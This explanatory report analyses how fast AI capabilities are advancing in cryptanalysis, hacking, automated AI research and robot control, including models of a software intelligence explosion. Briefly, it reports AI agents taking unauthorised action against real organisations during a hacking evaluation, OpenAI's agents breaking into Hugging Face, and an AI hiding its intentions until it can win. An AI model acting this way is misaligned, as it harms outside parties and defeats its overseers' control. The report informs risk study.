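Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in almost every real program it was pointed at. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the model could also find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption.

HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Working with one Anthropic researcher, Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the key's strength. Finding it took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to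 protect real data.

This looks like catch-up through added effort. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack, but had not worked out whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. General progress was still necessary, because it made this much skilled work available for $100,000. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

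A second result gives a rough test of the neglect explanation. Anthropic spent about the same amount on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type and one of the most studied of all ciphers. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, 200 to 800 times faster. This gain is far smaller than the one on HAWK, as one would expect if decades of work had already found most of the improvements. But these are only two cases, and the problems are quite different.

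### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained on all of Moonshot's data solved 90.5 percent, and the public version, trained without material about cyberattacks, solved 81 percent.

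K3.1 Pro is the same base model as K3 with much more training on top. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that its score on long coding tasks, a more general skill than hacking, rose by only about 5 points, from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. Its hacking score rose by 57 points, although points on different tests are not equivalent.

K3 seems to have been just short of a threshold. It scored 32 percent when UK AISI and CAISI ran a public test of the same kind of skill, which gives credit for partial progress towards an attack. But it did not gain full control of the target program, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on about 20. A model in that position can gain a lot from a moderate improvement. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says that Moonshot reports a steady rise in hacking ability as it increased training, which also suggests general progress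 towards a threshold.

Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, but he also reports that its training included security tasks, so some of the gain probably came from direct practice. Removing this material reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Such material may have contributed more than that, because Moonshot removed it only from the later stages of training, and the base model could already have learned from similar texts.

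The gain was also partly catching up. Moonshot says the model remains behind the best closed models, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects K3's weak hacking scores with an American official's accusation that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If the accusation is true and those outputs contained little about hacking, K3 may have lagged because it had seen too few examples.

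### A comparison with biology

In biology, an AI ability can pass expert level without a comparable jump in danger. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AI models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. General progress most likely explains this, since these tasks draw on the same reading and reasoning as many others.

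Such tests measure advice, but someone still has to carry out the physical work. Suppose a project has 30 steps and a person gets each one right 90 percent of the time. If an AI ensured that ten of the steps succeeded but could not help with the other twenty, the chance of finishing would rise from 4 to 12 percent. That increase is worrying, but much smaller than if the AI improved every step. In hacking, an AI can do the whole task itself. Robots or better guidance for beginners could narrow this difference between hacking and physical work.

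AISI also found that removing data from training makes open biological models safer and is selective, but that further training may restore the lost ability. Anyone can retrain an open model, so the 81 percent that K3.1 Pro scored after Moonshot removed hacking material may not be an upper limit either.

### How much warning would people get?

Suppose an AI's error rate per step starts at 20 percent and halves every six months. Its chance of completing a 30-step attack is 0.1 percent at first, 4 percent after six months, 21 percent after a year and 47 percent after eighteen months. People who count only completed attacks would get perhaps a year between the first rare success and a serious threat, and half that if errors halved every three months. People who track the average number of steps the AI completes would see the trend much sooner. So even without a fast takeoff, faster general progress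 leaves less time to prepare for each dangerous ability.

Such an ability also becomes widely available soon after it appears. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. The gap depends on the measure. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts about three months after Mythos Preview first completed it, but K3's average number of steps was closer to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months old. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released K3's weights.

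This is a problem for safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. If the threshold had been a complete takeover of AISI's network, Opus 4.6 would have passed as safe, with no takeovers in ten attempts. Two months later, the same company's next leading model succeeded three times. A threshold based on the average number of steps completed would have given earlier warning. Companies could also set the threshold low enough that a model just below it would still be safe after several more months of progress.

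Testing only new releases isn't enough either, since AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed with a newer version of the same model. Results also depend on how much computing a test allows. Models were still making progress on the simulated networks when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which cost roughly $85 per attempt for Opus 4.6. The wording of a request can also affect whether a model shows an ability. In Anthropic's first runs on AES, Mythos Preview wrote that there was nothing to find, and it made its discovery only after a researcher had repeatedly told it to look for harder and more original ideas. An ability can therefore seem to jump months after a model's release, when people ask for it properly.

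Failed or partial attacks may provide another kind of warning. AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation. People should expect evidence like this before a slow takeoff, though Yudkowsky's objection still applies to an AI that can hide its intentions until it can win.

Defenders can use the same models. AISI used several to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and one found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a security-testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Such early access gives defenders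 a chance to fix their systems before attackers have equally good models.

Defenders can also benefit from the way failures compound over long tasks. An attacker who succeeds at each of 30 steps 99 percent of the time completes 74 percent of attacks. If the defender makes just one unavoidable step succeed only 10 percent of the time, the figure falls to about 7 percent. But defenders have to fix weaknesses as well as find them, and Anthropic says that language models already find so many software bugs that people struggle to check and fix them all. Early access therefore helps defenders only to the extent that they can make repairs before attackers catch up.

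## Could automated AI research make a sudden catch-up jump?

A jump like the one in Go is unlikely, because AI companies already use their best models in their own research every day and spend heavily on it. But research could still become many times faster within a year or two. It could also speed up suddenly if companies held back from using AI and later started using it.

AI research matters more than any other domain because progress in it speeds up progress elsewhere. DeepMind's leap in Go did not speed up other people's work on proteins. If AI made AI research ten times faster, every ability that depends on better models would improve faster too. After about 13 months at that pace, AI would be ten years ahead of its old schedule in many fields at once.

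### Does AI research lag?

AI research is close to the opposite of a lagging domain. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human research. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same rate of growth in the company's data, though part of the rise may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

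OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they can do at a given success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown nearly fourfold. These figures therefore look like fast but ordinary progress. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents.

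The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. They also did very little high-level planning, and over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first half of the year needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

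AI lags at some parts of AI research, probably because they are hard to train rather than because developers have neglected them. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it has a strong incentive to work on those parts. Research judgment is probably hard to train because it can take months to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing, whereas a computer can check a proof in minutes.

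A public contest gives a cleaner measure of what agents can do alone. Competitors try to train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and by March 2026 they had cut the time to under 86 seconds. Each further 1 percent reduction costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only pursued random variation in the results. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, some of them easy and quick, but then got stuck. They were more cost-effective than people only for budgets up to about $3,000. In this contest, agents became useful well before they could replace people, though later models may get further.

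### How much faster has research become?

More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but METR's study of Anthropic found that its models are improving only about twice as fast as before October 2025.

According to Lorica, METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

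OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. A team that would give up 40 percent of its staff to keep the agents values them at least as much as a 1.7-fold increase in staff. The gain in overall progress should be smaller. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other kinds of labour and on computing power. This is well below METR's estimate for Anthropic, so estimates based on research inputs can differ greatly from estimates based on the resulting models.

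Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic crosses it if capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company said in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's results show that Anthropic has already met it, and adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

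A simple extrapolation can predict infinitely fast progress, but the predicted date depends heavily on how much the pace has recently increased. Suppose the pace of progress doubled over the past year, and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. The next doublings then take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, so the pace becomes infinite after one more year. If the pace instead rose by a factor of m over the past year, the same kind of curve reaches infinity after 1 ÷ (m − 1) more years. METR's range for m is 1.1 to 2.9, which gives between ten years and about six months. Including other companies' models lowers m to 1.4, which gives two and a half years.

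Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI R&D is accelerating several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He notes that the estimates could be wrong or that research could hit unforeseen bottlenecks.

### The handover from people to AI

Christiano expects no jump when AI takes over research from people. He argued in 2021 that AI would gradually get better at improving AI, as it does at other tasks. It would take over when it was about as fast as human researchers, because if it were much faster, it would have taken over earlier. The pace just after the handover should therefore resemble the pace just before. If AI had been improving twofold every year, he would expect the next doublings to take perhaps six months and then three months.

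This argument rules out a jump, but all the remaining doublings would still fit into about a year. The most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible to Christiano was a version of this in which AI can fully replace researchers but earlier systems have had no physical effect on the economy. He thought it fairly unlikely, but the present situation looks more like it than he expected, since research at Anthropic seems to have sped up a great deal while world output is growing at an ordinary rate.

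He also agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaZero did, the change would be extremely fast. He imagined investment in self-improvement going from a few individuals to $10 billion from Google within a few years. Such a sudden jump in investment is now hard to imagine, because agents already do more hours of work at OpenAI than people do.

Yudkowsky replied by comparing AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in a pile of uranium, which dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones and keeps growing if it produces 1.001. Similarly, he said, AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

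But a real nuclear pile below the threshold also has an outside source of neutrons, and human researchers play the same role in AI research. Suppose each improvement people make lets AI find k further improvements, and each of those lets it find k more. If the further improvements come quickly and k stays below 1, total progress is 1 ÷ (1 − k) times what people would achieve alone.

| Follow-up improvements (k) | Pace compared with people alone |
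|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The pace rises steeply before k reaches 1, so anyone who measures it can tell when the threshold is near. Enrico Fermi's team used this effect in 1942 when building the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. They measured the neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and predicted roughly which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction.

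If METR's tentative figures are right, k at Anthropic is a little over 0.4. The length of the warning depends on how fast k is rising, which nobody has measured. If k started at 0.5 and rose by 0.05 a month, research would be ten times faster after eight months, and two months later AI could sustain the process without people.

The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how long each generation takes. Neutrons can go through thousands of generations in seconds, which is why a difference of 0.002 in k matters. In AI research, a generation means finding an improvement, building it into a model and using that model to find the next one, which can take weeks or months. With one generation a month and k at 1.001, the rate at which AI finds improvements would take 58 years to double. Yudkowsky is right that a smoothly improving technology can have a threshold, but for AI research to accelerate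 suddenly, k would have to rise well above 1 or generations would have to become much shorter.

### The last tasks to automate

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 percent of the work 100 times faster while people still do the rest. The project now takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days, so it runs about 9 times faster. If AI then learns to do the last 10 percent 100 times faster too, the project takes one day, which is 100 times faster than it was originally.

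| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

Heavy effort doesn't remove this threshold. Companies could work as hard as they like on automating research and still see an elevenfold jump when they automate the last part of it. The better AI already is at the other parts, the larger that jump will be.

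The last 10 percent, though, probably consists of several tasks that AI will master at different times. If AI takes over half of it first, the speed-up rises from 9 times to 17 times before it reaches 100 times. AI can also help people with work it can't do alone. If it made them three times faster at all of the last 10 percent, the whole project would run about 24 times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Once those tasks take up most of a project's time, halving that time nearly doubles the pace of research, so companies have a strong incentive to make partial progress.

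A jump is more likely if the remaining tasks all depend on the same missing skill, such as judging which results to trust. Supervision could work this way. As long as agents make serious mistakes every few hours, someone has to keep checking them, and the project can't run much faster than that person. Once the agents are reliable enough to leave alone for weeks, the company can remove most of the checks at once, even though the agents might have improved only slightly.

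### Computing power and slow experiments

If the slow part of research is waiting for experiments, more capable agents can't simply take it over. By the same simple arithmetic, the estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* implies that engineering accounts for about 35 to 44 percent of the process, so even instantaneous engineering would make progress only 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast.

That arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats engineering and experiments as separate steps, when better researchers also need fewer experiments. They test ideas on small models first, notice bugs before a run starts and stop runs that are going wrong. Monitoring training runs, which OpenAI's agents did so well, is one way to use labour to save computing power.

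An episode at OpenAI provides some evidence that computing power is scarce. On August 7, the company restricted where researchers could run its Astra model because of signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59 percent, but researchers made up for about 85 percent of the decline by using more processors for other models. Since they found other uses for that much computing power within a week, they probably had a long queue of experiments.

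Agents need chips as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the supply of artificial researchers is growing faster than the supply of chips. But agent use at OpenAI can't keep doubling every month for long. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and agents would soon take chips away from experiments and paying customers.

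Experiments also take time, however many chips a company has. If every improvement needed a three-month training run to test, there could be only four rounds of improvement a year. Software that is ten times more efficient could train the same model in nine days, but companies normally use such savings to train a better model, so they would have to give up some capability to shorten the runs. Slow experiments therefore make an explosion within hours very unlikely, but one could still happen over months.

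### Models of a software intelligence explosion

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to model how these forces combine. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI that has fully automated research could keep speeding up its own progress without more chips. Better software lets a company run more and better artificial researchers on the same hardware, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

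The balance depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality also doubles the rate of research. But each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took three months.

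| r | Each doubling compared with the previous one | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 160 months |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 36 months |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 26 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |

Crossing r = 1 therefore makes no sudden difference. Progress eventually runs away at r = 1.05 but not at r = 0.95, yet the two cases reach their first thousandfold gain only ten months apart. After that, the software may be close to its physical or mathematical limits anyway.

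In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden give a central estimate for r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They expect full automation to speed up software progress about eightfold at first, with a range from 2 to 32. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 percent. A jump of more than ten years would be about as large as the one in Go, but across AI as a whole.

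The evidence about r is thin. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated it for several kinds of software in 2024 and found values of about 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In fields such as computer vision, computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers would have achieved without the extra computing power. Critics think they would have achieved much less.

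In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether research labour can replace computing power. In one version of their analysis, it could do so easily. In another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it was hard to substitute one for the other. An explosion driven by software alone is much less plausible in the second version, but the data were not enough to determine which version is right.

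Work by Gundlach and colleagues on language models raises a related problem. Ideas whose advantage grows with computing power, such as the transformer, would help less if the number of chips were fixed. But the number of chips isn't fixed, so this is a stronger reason to think software progress alone might stall than to think AI progress as a whole would. An acceleration over months or a few years seems more likely to me than a stall or an overnight explosion, though the range for r is wide enough to allow any of these.

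### Holding back and then stopping

Christiano concedes that a hard takeoff is likely if people hold back from using AI in research and then suddenly stop holding back. His crossover argument assumes that AI takes over research as soon as it is about as good as people. If people delay using it, it can be far better than they are by the time it starts.

Suppose AI could make research twice as fast this year, four times as fast next year and eight times as fast the year after. A company that used it throughout would double its pace each year. A company that refused to use it until the third year would go from the old pace to eight times that pace almost at once. Deliberate neglect would cause this catch-up jump, but a new paradigm found outside the main labs could leave similar gains unused by accident.

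Companies show little sign of holding back now, but that could change. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules.

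A slowdown does not necessarily lead to a jump. If companies stop training stronger models, AI's potential contribution to research stays roughly where it was, although chips and untested ideas may still accumulate. If only one company holds back, the others keep advancing the frontier, and only that company jumps when it resumes. The largest backlog would build up if all the leading companies kept training stronger models but did not use them for research.

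## Which important domains are still behind, and is robotics the main one?

Robotics is the most important domain where AI is still far behind people, and most of the gap is in handling objects. Robots can walk well and driverless cars carry passengers, but the best general-purpose models still can't reliably put a dish in a dishwasher. These models have been improving quickly since September 2026, and by one index, robot control is now one to two years ahead of its earlier trend.

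### How to measure a lag

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, allows rough comparisons between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, meaning operating websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind.

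Tesla's driving software was improving much more slowly, with a doubling about every 20 months. At these rates, computer use would stay two years behind software, while driving would fall another 16-fold behind every 20 months.

Single estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) gives a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This imprecision could explain a twofold difference between domains, but it is unlikely to explain a 50-fold one.

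METR had too few domains with short time horizons to say whether they would catch up or stagnate. In one of them, computer use, the best score on OSWorld, a test METR used, has since risen to match the 72.4 percent that people achieved, roughly tripling in about a year. Under METR's usual assumption about how much harder longer tasks are, the time horizon doubled roughly three and a half times. That is similar to the pace in software, so AI reached human level on this test without a catch-up jump.

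### One general ability or many separate ones?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The correlation was nearly as high across categories of benchmark (0.68) as within them (0.79). Epoch AI cautions that comparing models released years apart inflates such correlations, because newer models are better at almost everything.

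Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the weighted mix of scores that best explains the differences between models captures about half the variation. This mix gives similar positive weights to many benchmarks. A much smaller second factor mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics.

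Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because companies pay to improve all of them. In the deep world, a lagging domain should catch up by itself as general models improve. In the contingent world, it stays behind until a company works on it, and the gain may then be sudden.

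Epoch AI takes the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world. It suggests a better test would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether general models still improve on it. Robot control came close to being such a test in 2026.

### What is still behind

The table gives recent figures for several domains. The freelance and chart-reading scores are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the robot score is from *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software.

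| Domain | Recent figure |
|---|---|
| Reading charts | 73.4% |
| Remote freelance projects | 41.3% |
| Predicting RNA structures | Deep learning no better than traditional programs in 2024 |
| Driving (Tesla) | One doubling every 20 months, as of 2025 |
| Hardest tasks on real robot arms | About 10% |

The freelance score is already about twice that of the other models in Anthropic's comparison, so this lag seems to be shrinking fast. AI also lags in parts of AI research, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. METR still expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

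Robotics stands out because so much work is physical. Better software for office work can't build a house or harvest crops, and Christiano's test for takeoff depends on total output.

### Walking, driving and handling objects

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested walking and handling objects on the same simulated humanoid, which had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

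Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and never failed at playing a toy piano or fitting a part onto a cart.

Steering a walking robot to a goal is easier than keeping it upright. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that general models could not control a humanoid robot without a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that had already learned to move it.

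Researchers usually train such networks in simulation, by reinforcement learning. Thousands of simulated robots try random variations of their movements, and the program rewards the movements that carry them further without falling. The researchers also vary the robot's weight and the floor's friction, so that real conditions fall within the range the network has trained on.

Training in simulation works well for walking because the robot mostly touches the ground, and a computer can easily detect a fall. Handling objects is harder to simulate because cloth folds, cables bend and some parts fit only at one angle. A small error in the simulated friction can mean that the robot drops a cup instead of holding it. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes how researchers are extending simulation to this kind of work. NVIDIA's latest training software can simulate cloth and cables, and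 in one test it trained robot hands up to 2.5 times as fast as the previous version.

Driving is further along than handling objects. It requires controlling little more than steering and speed, and the goal is to avoid contact. Specialised systems already carry passengers, as Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) note in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. Progress largely means making rare failures rarer, which may be why Tesla's doublings took so long.

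### How a model turns an instruction into movement

In 2022, Google researchers built SayCan, which used a language model to break a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps. Other software had to produce the movements, which turned out to be the harder part (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

Google responded the following year with RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA). The researchers took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. At each step, the VLA receives a camera image and a written instruction, such as "move the banana to the number 3". It outputs numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. The largest version of RT-2 could output only one to three commands a second, which was too slow for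 many tasks.

Later systems often divide the work between models. In Helix, from the robot company Figure, a slow vision-language model guides a smaller network that issues commands 200 times a second. World action models, another recent design, predict both what the camera will see next and how the robot should move. This lets them learn from ordinary videos of people, which show the effects of actions but contain no robot commands.

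A general-purpose model can also control a robot without any of this training. It uses the images to choose where the gripper should go, and conventional software calculates the joint angles. This approach rarely worked until this year.

### The jump in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 attempts at each. Astra succeeded 22.5 percent of the time and ranked above all 40 specialist systems on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, released in April, succeeded only 0.9 percent of the time with the same software around it.

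The table compares Astra's success rates with those of DM0.5, the best specialist overall.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra solved equations with blocks in 40 percent of attempts, a task no specialist could do at all. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, while DM0.5 succeeded 59 percent of the time. Astra had a slight advantage in the comparison because it received written descriptions of the tasks that the specialists did not get.

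This was a very large improvement for general models in five months, but the record average for robot software of any kind rose only from 19.3 to 22.5 percent. The record rose so little because people tried Astra on robots as soon as it could beat the specialists.

General models had also shown signs of progress. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier tests by Anthropic in which newer models completed more and more parts of tasks, but at most 5.5 percent of whole tasks. As with long hacking attacks, counting only complete successes hid much of the improvement.

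Williams quotes Yale PhD student Haoxiang You as saying the result "kind of shocked people" in robotics. People had tried Astra on robots because it was good at making three-dimensional models. This fits Epoch AI's deep explanation, since better spatial reasoning seems to have carried over to a new field. But it isn't proof, because outsiders don't know what OpenAI included in Astra's training.

### The faster gains since then

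The next gains came within weeks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a test by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 percent of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which AI systems had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts.

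Playground combines many robot tests into an index on which every 400 points multiplies a system's odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark by ten. The leading system's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. At the previous year's rate, the ninefold gain would have taken about two and a half years, so robot control is a little over two years ahead of that trend. It is about 13 months ahead of Playground's two-year trend, in which the odds double every five months.

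Neither figure comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year mark, but some skills jumped by more than the average. On precision tasks, Playground found no measurable progress in the year to August, then a 21-fold rise in the odds within three months. That gain can't be expressed in years of earlier progress, because the earlier trend was flat.

Playground also compared robot skill with programming skill in 21 language models. The two mostly rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points above what its programming results predict, or about nine times the odds, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 190 above. Playground believes that companies have started training their models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If so, the September gain looks more like Epoch AI's deep world and the November gain more like its contingent one.

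### How reliable are the results?

RoboDojo scores depend heavily on who runs the test and how. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, measured 26.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while Zhang and colleagues found 22.5 percent. Anthropic announced 64.9 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, but ran the test internally. Three weeks later, the top entry on the public leaderboard scored only 36.05, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). That entry is a specialist world action model, so specialised systems are still competitive.

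Results on real robots vary even more. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 40 percent of real-robot attempts without demonstrations. It reliably picked up objects and put them down, but failed some tasks entirely. It scored 11.1 percent on a set of simulated tasks that required exact angles and coordinated turning.

Systems built around general models can do much better on a few chosen tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that one using Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts across twelve real tasks, compared with 49 for a world action model and 30 for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Only the Claude system could recover from robot errors during the test, but it still succeeded 94 times without that help.

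Robots' Last Exam, a new benchmark set in real workplaces, is at the other extreme, with tasks such as making milk tea and coffee. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on handling objects, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). The gap between 96 percent and zero is mostly due to differences between the tasks. A demonstration, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon teaching a humanoid to throw beanbags at a target, is even weaker evidence of how a robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

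### How much do robots lack data?

Robots have no record of movements comparable to the vast supply of text that language models learn from. In 2025 the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg called this a "100,000-year data gap", based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. He argued for using conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, so that they can collect data while they work.

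NVIDIA's GR00T 2, a world action model announced in November, shows how far the supply of training data has grown. Yi (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet Huxiu that NVIDIA trained it on about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of people controlling robots remotely. Watching all of it would take about 50 years, and watching the remote-control data alone would take less than three. By Goldberg's yardstick, the gap is still about 2,000-fold.

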